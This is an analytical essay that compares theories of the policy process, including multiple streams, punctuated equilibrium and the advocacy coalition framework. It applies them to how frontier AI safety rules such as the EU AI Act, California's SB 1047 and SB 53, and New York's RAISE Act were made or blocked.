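# Which theories of the policy process explain how frontier AI safety rules were made

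## What is being explained and how a theory can be tested against it

The policy process is how governments take up a problem, weigh possible responses, and either turn one into law or drop the matter. Political scientists have developed several theories of it, mostly by studying older subjects such as transport, health care and pollution. Some theories emphasise timing, while others emphasise alliances that fight over a subject for years, organised interests, the number of actors who can block a law, or governments copying one another.

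Since 2021 governments have had to decide what to do about the most capable AI models. By late 2026 the European Union and three American states had laws on them, Britain and the United States had public institutes to test them, California's governor had vetoed one prominent bill, and the US Congress had passed no law on them. A general theory of lawmaking should explain some of these outcomes. Whether it does depends on which ones it addresses and whether any of them could have counted against it.

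### Frontier safety rules and the cases

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A frontier safety rule is a legal duty on the developer of such a model, meant to prevent severe harm. The usual duties are to publish a safety framework (a document that describes how the developer checks for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them), test the model, report serious incidents to a public body, and submit to an outside audit. Laws on deepfakes or hiring software don't count as frontier safety rules, even when they cover uses of a frontier model.

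Legislators also need a way to decide who the duties apply to. They have mostly used the amount of computation that went into training a model, sometimes together with the developer's annual revenue. Neither figure measures danger, but officials can check both without testing anything.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed version. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A model trained with at least 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) counts as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and the European Commission can put a model below that threshold in the same category. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and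 its hardware against attack. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, is a borderline case under the definition. Its threshold was ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and it required developers to report safety test results only if they had run tests.

| Case | Date | Outcome |
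|---|---|---|
| British AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Created without a statute |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Created without a statute |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | Adopted |
| California SB 1047 | 29 September 2024 | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | Adopted |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Adopted |
| Amendment of the EU AI Act | May 2026 | Provisional agreement |
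| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Adopted |
| Frontier AI law in the US Congress | To late 2026 | Not passed |

The date of the EU amendment comes from an op-ed by the FII Institute (2026), a Saudi foundation. The op-ed's hostility to the Act is more reason to doubt its account of the Act's costs than the date of the deal. The table includes the two institutes, although they impose no duties, because setting up a testing body by executive decision is also a choice about frontier safety, and a theory should be able to explain why a government took that route.

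### How a bill becomes law

In the EU, the executive, called the Commission, drafts the proposal. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, each settle a position and must then agree on one text. They usually do so in trilogues, which are closed negotiations that the Commission also attends. The Council normally needs a qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. A regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state.

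Adopting the Act did not settle all the rules. The Commission can update the 10^25 threshold, and the Act left much of the detail on how developers should manage systemic risk to codes of practice that the EU's AI Office was to draw up with the companies' help.

Lawmaking in an American state has fewer stages. Both chambers of the legislature pass the same bill, and the governor signs or vetoes it. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber in California and New York, and a three-fifths vote in Illinois, though they seldom try.

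A valid federal law preempts, or displaces, state law on the same subject if the two conflict or if Congress has barred states from legislating on it. Congress can therefore remove state frontier safety rules without writing any of its own.

### Four outcomes

"Explaining the AI Act" or "explaining SB 1047" can mean answering at least four questions: whether the issue reached the agenda, meaning that officials gave it serious attention; why it did so in that year and not three years earlier or later; why the rule has the content it does, such as a threshold of 10^25 operations, or incident reports but no licence; and whether the proposal became law.

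SB 1047 reached the agenda, acquired detailed content and passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it. A theory might explain the first three facts very well without explaining the veto at all.

*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of this literature for the Brookings Institution, treats agenda setting and adoption as distinct for the same reason. The multiple streams framework, perhaps the best-known theory of timing, began as an account of how issues reach agendas. A standing criticism was that it didn't explain why so many of those issues never led to a policy. Later scholars added a second stage for the decision itself, where party numbers and veto powers matter.

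Signé also reports a 2024 study by Schiff that compared attention to AI on social media with attention in Congress. Public attention led congressional attention on AI in general and on its economic side, but not on its ethics. This is good evidence about the agenda but hardly any about adoption, since Congress has given AI a great deal of attention and passed no frontier law.

Some theories that seem to compete are explaining different things. An explanation of why California's legislature was voting on AI catastrophe in 2024 and an explanation of why the governor could stop the bill alone can both be right. Zaks (2017) goes further in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, arguing that mutually exclusive explanations are extremely rare in social science, yet the standard methods give explicit guidance only for that case. Zaks reanalysed a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis, an Anglo-French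 confrontation of 1898, and found that the same evidence could support new and sometimes contradictory conclusions without the assumption that the explanations excluded each other.

Theories should be compared by how well they explain the same outcome. This is probably hardest when the outcome is the content of a rule. A theory of timing gives no reason to expect a compute threshold of 10^25 rather than 10^26 operations, and most theories of influence predict only whose wishes the threshold will reflect.

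### Comparing a theory with a case

Statistics are of little use here because there are so few cases and most of them differ in several ways at once. Political scientists have two methods for this situation.

In the congruence method, the researcher works out what should be true of the case if a theory holds, then compares this with the evidence. In *If similarity is the challenge*, Haverland (2010) argues that for an explanation to succeed, its implications must fit the evidence and those of its rivals must not. The second condition is harder to meet. Since a theory seldom yields one precise prediction, he recommends deriving a pattern of predictions about which actors take part, what motivates them, and in what order things happen. His large-scale example is a study of EU lawmaking in which a research team tested seven models of decision-making against 162 disputed points in 66 Commission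 proposals, so the models could be compared on the same material.

Blatter (2012), in *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously*, advises that researchers should ideally choose their theories first, then look for cases where a theory is especially likely or especially unlikely to hold. A theory in which industry gets what it wants is especially likely to hold in California, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. If California enacted a rule against the industry's united opposition, that would be stronger evidence against the theory than the same event in a state with no developers.

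But a theory can fit the events and still be wrong about what caused them. Suppose public alarm about AI rises and a safety law follows. The alarm may have caused the law, or rapid progress in the models may have caused both, with officials reacting directly to the progress. In the second case, the law would have come without the alarm.

The usual remedy is process tracing, which means checking whether the steps an explanation implies happened, and in the right order. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, distinguishes four tests by whether passing is necessary for accepting the explanation, sufficient, both or neither. The table applies them to an invented example, the claim that OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 put general-purpose models on the EU's agenda.

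| Test | Evidence to look for | If it is there | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Press coverage of such models rose after the release | Slight support | Slight doubt |
| Hoop | Official drafts from before the release had no provisions on such models | The claim stays in the running | The claim is out |
| Smoking gun | An official's note from the time gives the release as the reason for taking up the subject | Strong confirmation | Some doubt |
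| Doubly decisive | A complete record of officials' reasons names the release and nothing else | Confirmation, and rivals are out | The claim is out |

Evidence of the last kind almost never exists, and Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly. Which test a fact belongs to depends on what the researcher already knows and assumes. Old drafts that mention general-purpose models only in passing would refute the claim on one reading and only slightly weaken it on another. It helps to decide which reading applies before opening the drafts.

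### A study in which every explanation passed

A comparison of theories can easily end without ruling any of them out. In *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform in the European Union* (2022), Ronit Justo-Hanani studied the early years of the AI Act, before its adoption, and considered three explanations for the reform: global economic competition, the EU's institutional structure, and the policy preferences of actors inside the Union. She concluded that all three were key drivers.

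That result may be true. Zaks's point about compatible explanations allows for it, and it would be odd if competition, institutions and interests had played no part in a law of this size. But it gives a reader little help in choosing a theory for the next case. The Commission's proposal was one event with one outcome, and almost any account of EU politics would predict some regulation, in steps, after consultation, so the outcome can't distinguish between the three theories.

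An observation that was inconsistent with one framework but expected under another would have shown which of the two explains the reform better. If global competition drove the reform, legislators should not have added duties while the main competitor had none and European firms were warning that they would fall behind. The account from domestic preferences would be weaker if clauses that organised groups strongly opposed survived while clauses nobody contested disappeared. The account from institutional structure would be weaker if the text changed sharply although the same bodies, holding the same positions, still had to agree to it. Each of these things could have happened, and some may have.

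Regulatory capture, the idea that rules come to suit the industry they are meant to govern, can be tested against the AI Act's threshold because the threshold is a specific number. Smith and colleagues report that, according to the Commission, the threshold of 10^25 operations already covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini. If big developers wanted to escape the duties, capture predicts the wrong threshold, since they would have wanted one above the models they were already selling, and the American order had just set a higher one.

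In another version of capture, big developers welcome heavy rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. A low threshold may not suit this version, because a threshold based on training computation mostly spares small firms, except those with very large open-source models, which get no exemption at this level. A researcher who says only "capture" and picks the version after seeing the threshold can claim success whether it is high or low. A researcher who wrote down the version beforehand would have a test, on one provision, that the theory could fail. The test would be modest, since one number is not enough to show who shaped a whole law.

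### Failed bills and hindsight

Justo-Hanani's case was also limited because the proposal went forward. A cause that was present when one bill succeeded may have been just as present when another failed, and studying a successful case alone cannot rule that out, whatever the method.

Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues (2016) measured how much this can distort research on policy diffusion, the spread of policies from one government to others. A review of earlier American work covered 23 policies, which had reached just over 29 states on average, so researchers had mostly studied policies that spread widely. The team studied interstate compacts, agreements that states may join or ignore, because a full list of them exists. Of the 43 compacts open to every state, 20 had ten members or fewer. The team ran the same statistical model on all 43 and then on the 19 that at least 20 states had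 joined.

Among the popular compacts, the influence of neighbouring states looked more than twice as large as it did across the full list, and the effect of a policy's complexity more than four times as large. The number of previous adopters, which the team used as a measure of learning, had almost twice the effect in the full list that it had among the popular compacts. Involvement by professional associations seemed to make no difference among the popular compacts but a clear positive difference overall. The team cautions that compacts are not ordinary laws, so the exact ratios should not be applied to AI.

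The problem runs in the same direction here. Someone who studied only California, New York and Illinois would see similar rules in three states and might well credit copying, without looking at the states where legislators could read the same California text and did not copy it. The comparison has to include SB 1047 and the record of Congress for the same reason.

Hindsight bias is harder to avoid. Almost no scholars predicted the collapse of the Soviet Union, but afterwards many found enough causes to make it look inevitable. Anyone who applies these theories in late 2026 already knows how each case ended and can unintentionally interpret a theory to fit the outcome.

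A partial defence is to ask what a theory implied the day before the outcome. On 28 September 2024, SB 1047 had passed both chambers and was awaiting the governor's decision. A theory gets credit for the veto only if, given the facts known that day, it implied that a veto was more likely than for the typical California bill. Documents written before the outcome are better evidence for this test than interviews afterwards, because people revise their memories to fit what happened.

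The cases are not independent either. Legislators in New York and Illinois could see what had happened in California, and SB 53 came from the same senator as the bill that California's governor had vetoed a year earlier. The table's nine rows therefore provide fewer than nine independent tests, and a theory that fits all three state laws may have passed something closer to one test than three.

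## Theories about timing: multiple streams and punctuated equilibrium

Two theories of the policy process deal mainly with when change happens. John Kingdon's multiple streams framework is about when a proposal gets its chance. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium theory covers longer periods and tries to explain why a policy area can barely change for decades and then change a great deal within a few years. Both start from the fact that officials cannot attend to everything at once.

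### The three streams

Kingdon, an American political scientist, set out his framework in a 1984 book on health and transport policy in Washington. He borrowed from the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and people move around an institution more or less separately and combine when somebody has to make a decision.

*Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) lists the assumptions of the multiple streams framework as it applies to democracies, before extending it to autocracies. Policymakers often don't know what they want on an issue until late in the process. They have little time for any one issue, and they face ambiguity, because people can understand the same facts in several ways. More information reduces uncertainty but not ambiguity. For example, COVID-19 was at once a matter of public health, civil rights, economic policy and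 globalisation, and more data about the virus could not settle which of these it "really" was. The same is probably true of a powerful AI model, which a legislator can see as an export success or a security threat.

The problem stream contains conditions that officials may come to regard as problems. Officials may notice a condition when an indicator such as the crime rate worsens, a focusing event occurs, or an existing programme draws complaints. Someone, known in the literature as a problem broker, still has to persuade them that the condition is a problem they should deal with.

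In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government develop, criticise and combine proposals, often for years. Most proposals are dropped. Training material from Cochrane, the health research network, lists Kingdon's criteria for survival: a proposal must be technically feasible, fit the dominant values and the national mood, and look acceptable given expected constraints, such as the budget or political opposition. A duty to publish a safety framework would do well on all three. A rule that depends on a test nobody knows how to run would fail the first, and a licensing system that needs a large new agency might fail the third.

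The political stream consists of government, parliament, parties, interest groups and the national mood, which is public opinion as politicians perceive it.

Kingdon assumed that developments in one stream do not affect the others. Critics doubt this, since politicians influence which experts are heard. Herweg and her co-authors answer that the streams need only flow as if they were independent. The assumption then helps to organise a case study, but evidence can no longer refute it.

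### Windows and coupling

Agenda change becomes much more likely when a policy window opens. According to Herweg and colleagues, a window can open in the problem stream or the political stream but never in the policy stream, so a better proposal cannot open one by itself. A problem window opens when an indicator worsens badly or a crisis draws attention, and the government is very likely to act once the problem seems to threaten its re-election. A political window opens when the government changes or the national mood shifts.

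Policy entrepreneurs then try to couple the streams. Suppose a group of researchers has spent three years promoting a duty to report serious AI incidents. If an accident happens, they present the duty as the remedy. If voters instead elect a governor who campaigned against large technology companies, they present the same text as a way to keep the governor's promise. This order of events is the framework's most distinctive feature. In the theorists' words, "policy-making resembles solutions looking for suitable problems rather than the other way around". Their strongest argument is that the framework explains, more easily than a rational model of government can, why a proposal that failed in one year can succeed in a later one when neither the proposal nor the underlying condition has changed much.

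Coupling also needs a political entrepreneur, an elected leader such as a minister, who will try to assemble a majority. Policy entrepreneurs do better if they have access to such people, persist, and negotiate well.

A simpler version of Kingdon's model circulates among people who want AI safety laws. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, recommends preparing a binder of proposals and waiting for a crisis. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a large bank rescue three weeks after Lehman Brothers failed. One reader objected that the Trump administration had made many radical changes without any crisis. This is a good objection to a model in which only crises matter, but not to Kingdon's, in which a change of government can also open a window.

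### Focusing events

Thomas Birkland defines focusing events narrowly, as sudden, relatively uncommon, usually harmful events confined to a particular place. He found in 1998 that they do not automatically open policy windows. In Signé's summary, much depends on whether the public is already interested in the subject, whether the causes and harm are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise.

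If Birkland is right, AI fits this kind of politics poorly. The cause of an AI failure is often hard to establish, and the harm may be spread thinly over many people in many places. The same incident could lead to a bill in a state where safety groups already have staff and a draft, and to nothing in a neighbouring state without them. Counting incidents and laws would therefore be a poor test of his account unless the researcher also knew who was organised beforehand.

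### From the agenda to the decision

Later scholars added a second stage to the framework, which begins when a proposal reaches the agenda and opens a decision window. A political entrepreneur then tries to put together the votes through package deals, concessions, and sometimes manipulation.

Signé describes a 2024 revision by Øvald, who argues that the first stage usually produces a commitment to act, not a finished proposal. If a finished proposal for frontier safety rules enters the decision stage, bargaining should mostly trim it. If only a commitment enters, the people who bargain over the law also write much of it, and the original advocates may have little to do with its details. Comparing successive drafts of a bill can show which happened.

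Entrepreneurs can also influence the process. Signé reports three methods that Johannesson and Qvist identified in 2020: keeping opponents out of the preparatory work, dividing the subject among specialists so that few people look at the controversial parts, and moving forward in steps small enough that decision-makers commit before they see the whole.

### Can anyone recognise a window in advance?

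The standard objection to the multiple streams framework is that scholars recognise a policy window only afterwards. If a law passes, they can say a window was open, and if it fails, they can say the window was shut or nobody used it well, so no outcome could count against the theory.

Scholars' use of the framework makes this worse. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 whose writers claimed in the abstract to apply it. They also quote a 2016 review of some 300 earlier articles, which found that analysts used the same terms but defined them differently. The organisers of a 2025 conference panel, who work with the framework themselves, admit in the panel's programme, IPPA's *Multiple Streams Framework*, that its metaphors make it easy to take up and have led to imprecise research. Scholars have also kept adding streams.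 Signé's review mentions process, programme, social and technology streams. Adding a stream whenever the framework fails to explain something makes it harder to refute.

Defenders reply that they now state the conditions beforehand, such as a problem that threatens the government's re-election. In *Multiple streams analysis*, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) went further and proposed indicators for each stream. For the problem stream, these are sudden changes in social indicators, focusing events, and feedback that links the problem to an earlier policy failure. For the policy stream, they are feasibility, agreement with prevailing norms, and acceptable cost. For the politics stream, they are whether the governing party has made the issue its own, whether the proposal fits the perceived mood, and how much organised opposition it faces.

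This reply seems about half successful. A researcher could have recorded nearly all of these things the day before a vote, and so could identify a window without knowing the result. But the hypotheses are only about what becomes "more likely", so no single law or failure refutes them, and there are few frontier safety laws to count. Researchers also use the word "window" loosely. Kingdon's windows are brief, while one study of American AI policy, discussed below, covers five years of documents and includes the remark that "the policy window is not yet closed".

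### Subsystems, images and venues

Multiple streams is weaker on long periods when little happens, which Baumgartner and Jones set out to explain. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) write in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that most models account for either stability or change, whereas punctuated-equilibrium theory "encompasses both."

A government can deal with thousands of issues at a time only because it leaves nearly all of them to policy subsystems. Within a subsystem, the same officials, experts and interest groups bargain year after year and make small adjustments. Congress and the president can take up only a few issues at once.

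Baumgartner and Jones call a subsystem dominated by one interest a policy monopoly. It depends on a policy image, a simple and widely accepted understanding of the subject that mixes facts with emotional appeal. Their best-known example is civil nuclear power in the United States. A small community controlled it while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. That control began to collapse once opponents had spread an image of danger and environmental damage.

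Officials can reverse a policy without changing their preferences. They may want both growth and safety throughout, but they tend to think about one side of a question at a time, so a policy can change when their attention moves from growth to safety.

The other half of the mechanism is the venue, the institution with authority over the issue. A group that loses in Congress can try a state legislature, a court or a regulator, which is called venue shopping. Image and venue reinforce each other. Baumgartner (2012) describes how a new institution's first moves to claim an issue strengthen the rival image, and the process then builds on itself.

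Venue shopping doesn't always help the weaker side. Baumgartner and his co-authors cite Virginie Guiraudon's research on European immigration policy, in which immigrant-rights groups won in national courts and their opponents then used the EU to weaken those victories. In AI policy, a safety group that turns from Congress to Sacramento and a company that asks Congress to preempt California's law are both venue shopping.

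American crime policy is an example of a burst. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings about crime all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures then stopped moving together, and crime policy returned to the specialists. It is unclear which of the three rose first, because each fed the others.

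A burst of policy change can begin without a disaster. Punctuated equilibrium theorists compare policy to a pile of sand on which grains fall steadily. Most grains do nothing, a few start small slides, and occasionally one no bigger than the rest starts a very large slide. The agencies and rules created during a burst tend to stay in place after public attention has moved elsewhere.

### The evidence from budgets

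Budgets provide the main statistical evidence for punctuated equilibrium because they record many decisions on the same scale over many years. If governments adjusted each programme in proportion to changing needs, the yearly percentage changes should roughly follow a normal, bell-shaped curve. If officials neglect most programmes and occasionally focus intensely on one, there should be more tiny and huge changes, and fewer moderate ones, than in a normal curve.

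Kurtosis measures this. It is the average of the fourth power of each change's distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The normal curve has a kurtosis of 3. The table shows two invented governments with twenty programmes each. In every group, half the programmes grow and half shrink.

| | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes | 8 programmes, by 2% | 18 programmes, by 1% |
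| Moderate changes | 8 programmes, by 9% | None |
| Large changes | 4 programmes, by 17% | 2 programmes, by 30% |
| Standard deviation | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Kurtosis | 2.3 | 9.8 |

For Government B, the variance is (18 × 1² + 2 × 30²) / 20 = 90.9. The average fourth power is (18 × 1⁴ + 2 × 30⁴) / 20, or about 81,001. Dividing that by 90.9² gives 9.8. The two governments' standard deviations are almost equal, so this usual measure of spread would not distinguish a government that adjusts from one that ignores most things and makes large changes to a few.

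Real budgets look like Government B's. Baumgartner and colleagues examined 60 categories of US federal spending authority from 1947 to 2003, corrected for inflation, and found that the distribution of changes had a tall, narrow peak, few moderate values and long tails. Other researchers found the same pattern in American states, Texas school districts, Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium. These findings are the strongest evidence for the theory. Its proponents wrote in 2006 that "every study examining public budgets has found this pattern".

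The theory also implies that the pattern varies by stage, because each stage at which more people have to agree adds friction, so pressure builds up before anything changes. In the United States, changes in hearings, news coverage and bill introductions are distributed closer to the normal curve than changes in laws and budgets are. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, used several decades of records and found the same increase in friction towards the later stages in the United States, Belgium and Denmark.

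This evidence has limits. Workman and Thomas (2024) report a debate about whether L-kurtosis, a version of kurtosis that is less distorted by a single extreme value, captures the small steps and sudden departures that the theory describes. Wars and recessions can also produce long tails even when policy images and venues play no part, although outside shocks are a weaker explanation for why the pattern appears at every level of government. Above all, the distribution shows that some programmes will jump, but not which ones or when. The theory's founders admit that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations".

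Shockley's *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change*, a critique of punctuated equilibrium theory, applies Karl Popper's standard that the better theory is the one that can be tested more severely. By that standard, the theory is strong for budgets but weak for a single AI law, because it predicts the distribution of policy changes and not individual ones. *Point Predictions and the Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* reduces this weakness a little by linking particular jumps in the American nuclear budget to the attention of Congress and the president, but it is a proof of concept in one field.

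### How researchers have applied multiple streams to AI

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government had selected as its key strategic papers on AI. He labelled over 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions and events they mention. He called events such as technical advances, military rivalry and adoption by industry "traditional", and scandals, disasters and protests "transformative".

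Forty of the documents mention at least one traditional event, and ten mention a transformative one. Nearly 96% of all the events mentioned are traditional. The documents hardly mention biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests, crashes of self-driving cars, or the warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The officials seldom referred to harmful events. Schiff's definition of an event is much broader than Birkland's, so the number of focusing events in Birkland's sense must be even smaller.

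Ethics features in 57 of the documents, almost as many as the 59 that discuss innovation, but it seldom led to a specific measure. Schiff tentatively explains this using Kingdon's criteria for survival. He suggests that privacy did fairly well because technical fixes were available, while action on inequality was harder to specify and fitted American political values less well. His counts also bear on punctuated equilibrium, although he did not set out to test it. By 2020 federal documents contained a rival to the image of AI as a source of growth, but it had not yet changed what agencies proposed to do.

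The study is limited because Schiff did all the coding himself, the documents come mostly from the executive branch, and the latest date from two years before ChatGPT. The documents are useful mainly as a baseline for judging whether officials' view of AI changed later.

Other researchers have proposed adding a technology stream to the framework, in which developers, manufacturers, suppliers and users mostly confine themselves to promoting an innovation. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) put the largest technology companies at the centre of this stream, and argue that these companies are active in every stream and pursue their own interests more than innovation. Their paper, *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, treats the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event that increased the companies' power, though the launch hardly fits Birkland's definition because it did no sudden harm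 in a particular place.

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) take the idea further in a second article, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*. They argue that these companies are prominent in all the streams, influence every stage of policymaking, and work across many subsystems at once. Signé's account of their work gives examples. The companies draw attention to some problems, such as the regulation of generative AI, ahead of others, such as AI ethics. They also present their own platforms as solutions and pay for lobbying and research.

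If this is right, the assumption of independent streams fails for AI, since the same actors could open a policy window and supply the policy proposals. But the idea is difficult to test in its current form. The researchers say that institutions and politics limit the companies' influence, so their account would fit either a weak or a strong law. A test would require identifying the companies' preferred definition of the problem before officials adopted one, then checking whether the official definition followed it.

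### Predictions that could prove false

Each theory implies several things about frontier safety rules that might turn out not to be so.

| Theory | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | Rules reach a vote soon after a window opens, through a problem that threatens re-election, a new government or a swing in the national mood | Several rules reach a vote with none of these in the year before |
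| Multiple streams | The main duties in a law existed as proposals before the window opened | Officials devised the main duties afterwards |
| Multiple streams | Duties that become law are ones specialists already thought workable, affordable and acceptable | A law imposes duties that most specialists had dismissed |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Large new duties follow a shift in the policy image from growth to danger and the arrival of new institutions | Large new duties arrive while the growth image prevails and the same bodies are in charge |
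| Punctuated equilibrium | Advocates who lose in one venue take the issue to another | They give up, although other venues are open |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Long inaction ends in a burst, and what the burst creates outlasts public attention | Duties grow by similar steps each year, or lawmakers undo them once attention fades |

Six months or two years would also be defensible in place of the one-year limit in the first row, but a researcher has to set the limit before looking at the cases. The predictions rest mainly on statements of the theories from 2006 to 2022, before any government had adopted a frontier safety law, which gives a little protection against hindsight.

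Some cases would fit one theory better than the other. If a state passed a frontier safety law soon after a new governor took office, while the press still wrote about AI mainly as a source of growth, that would fit multiple streams and count against punctuated equilibrium. If coverage instead turned gradually towards danger, courts and agencies began to claim authority over AI, and a law followed without a crisis, an election, a marked swing in the national mood or any identifiable entrepreneur, punctuated equilibrium would explain it better. When attention, institutions and politics all change together, as they did over crime in 1968, timing can't show which theory fits better. The more useful evidence is then probably where the text of the law came from and how old it was.

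## Theories about who decides: coalitions, organised interests, veto players and copying

Theories of timing don't explain who gets their way once a proposal has its chance. Four other sets of theories try to explain this through alliances built on shared beliefs, the groups with most to gain or lose, the actors who can block a law, and what other governments have already done.

### The advocacy coalition framework

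The American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s. They thought that earlier research paid too little attention to scientific information and followed policies for too short a time. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, recommend studying a policy for ten years or more and counting scientists, journalists and officials as participants, along with lobbyists and legislators.

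The framework sorts beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as views on how far governments should restrain companies to prevent uncertain harm. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one subject, for example that frontier models could cause a catastrophe, so their developers should have legal duties. Secondary beliefs, which people give up first, concern details such as the computing threshold or the number of days a company has to report an incident.

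An advocacy coalition is a group of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions. They may draw up joint plans or only exchange information. A subsystem usually contains one to five coalitions, and its policies reflect the beliefs of whichever coalition is winning.

The framework's main strength is explaining why new evidence so often fails to end a dispute. People interpret evidence through their beliefs, and each coalition tends to exaggerate its opponents' power and malice, which Sabatier and his colleagues named the devil shift. A failed safety test might convince one coalition that frontier models need regulation and the other that voluntary testing works.

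Coalitions learn from each other most readily when their conflict is moderate and there is accepted data on the subject. Predictions of catastrophe from AI rest on little accepted data, so the framework implies that each side will mostly learn things that confirm its view. Researchers can run the same test on a model many times, which helps, but people who would misuse a model adapt to its safeguards. New evidence can still matter through a policy broker, who mainly wants to limit conflict and find a reasonable settlement, and who may change position when neither coalition does.

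Weible and Nohrstedt list four paths to a major change, meaning a change in the policy core. An event outside the subsystem, such as an election, can shift power between coalitions. An event inside it, such as an accident, can shift power too, and makes it easier to blame the people in charge. A coalition can learn, or the coalitions can negotiate, most often when both find the present situation intolerable and neither has another venue to try.

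The most important hypothesis for frontier safety rules is that the core of a government programme will not change significantly while the coalition that introduced it holds power in that jurisdiction, unless a higher jurisdiction imposes the change. If so, a state's frontier safety law should keep its main duties until the opposing coalition wins control of the state or Congress preempts the law. Removing those duties under the same leadership would refute the hypothesis, but delays and smaller fines would not, because they are secondary. Researchers have to decide in advance which provisions form the core, because otherwise they could classify any removed provision as secondary.

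President Trump's revocation of President Biden's executive order fits the hypothesis, but almost any theory would expect a new president from the other party to revoke some of a predecessor's orders. The EU is a better test because no higher jurisdiction can impose a change on it. But if the core survived there, policy feedback, in which a law creates groups with a stake in keeping it, could also explain why.

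The advocacy coalition framework's account of change is weaker. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith originally held that major change requires a large shock from outside the subsystem. In the revised version, it can also follow an internal shock, learning, a negotiated agreement or any combination of these, but none is sufficient. Almost any major law probably follows at least one of them. Weible and Nohrstedt concede that theorists largely don't know how a coalition turns an opportunity into policy, and they report mixed evidence on whether coalitions keep their members over time. In *The advocacy coalition framework*, Dowding considers the framework largely descriptive and most of its hypotheses relatively trivial, with little evidence to confirm them.

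### Coalitions in a new field

The framework suits old disputes with settled sides, which AI policy lacked when legislators took it up. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators and received responses from 129 legislative offices (about 2%) in 44 states, not including California or Texas.

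Of those who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties hardly differed on either question, but they did differ on policy instruments. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans.

This is nearly the reverse of what the framework describes, in which opponents disagree about the problem and can bargain over the details. Perhaps the general questions were too vague to touch anyone's policy core beliefs. The choice between formal and informal regulation may also have been more than a detail, reflecting a deep core belief about the size of government that legislators held long before they had a view on AI.

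Jacobson and her colleagues then traced AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. Idaho's 2019 bill concerned software that assesses defendants before trial. Its supporters first wanted to require proof that the software was free of bias. When critics disputed that bias was a problem, the sponsor dropped this requirement but kept a duty to open documents about the software to the public, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, a 2019 law requiring employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to review video interviews won support from both parties. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race.

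Colorado's legislature split along party lines in 2021 over the use of AI in insurance pricing. Insurers and chambers of commerce testified on one side, civil rights and consumer groups on the other, and no academics appeared. The next year the legislature restricted facial recognition with some Republican votes, although that law was stricter. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it. The bill covered schools as well as the police, which kept it from becoming another dispute about crime.

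Jacobson and colleagues call this last tactic subsystem shopping. It means choosing which existing policy field an issue will seem to belong to, whereas venue shopping means choosing an institution. Subsystem shopping is possible only while the issue has no field of its own. The researchers describe coalitions at this stage as embryonic, and warn that the early agreement may have been a "pseudo-consensus", because Republicans could accept a light rule to prevent a heavier one while Democrats could accept it as a first step towards a heavier one.

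The study covers only bills that passed, so it can't show how often partisanship killed a bill, and none of the laws concerned frontier models. The coalition framework is also hard to apply here, because the study's four years are too short to test its hypothesis that allies and opponents stay the same for a decade, and frontier safety rules are newer still. If coalitions have formed since, the framework should fit the later cases better than the earlier ones. Jacobson and her co-authors think lobbying has become more coordinated, and Brookings' *Five points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* describes the subject as ideologically polarised under the second Trump administration.

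Two studies have looked for coalitions in AI policy, at the US federal and European levels. *The Dynamics of AI Policymaking in the US* (2025), a conference paper, finds two under President Biden, one favouring minimal regulation and the other stricter controls, and attributes the scarcity of binding federal rules to the first coalition's influence. This is plausible, but a split between supporters of more and less regulation would fit almost any regulatory dispute. It may also group people who fear discrimination by AI with people who fear catastrophe from it, although their policy core beliefs could be quite different. Congress might also have passed no binding rules even if neither coalition had lobbied.

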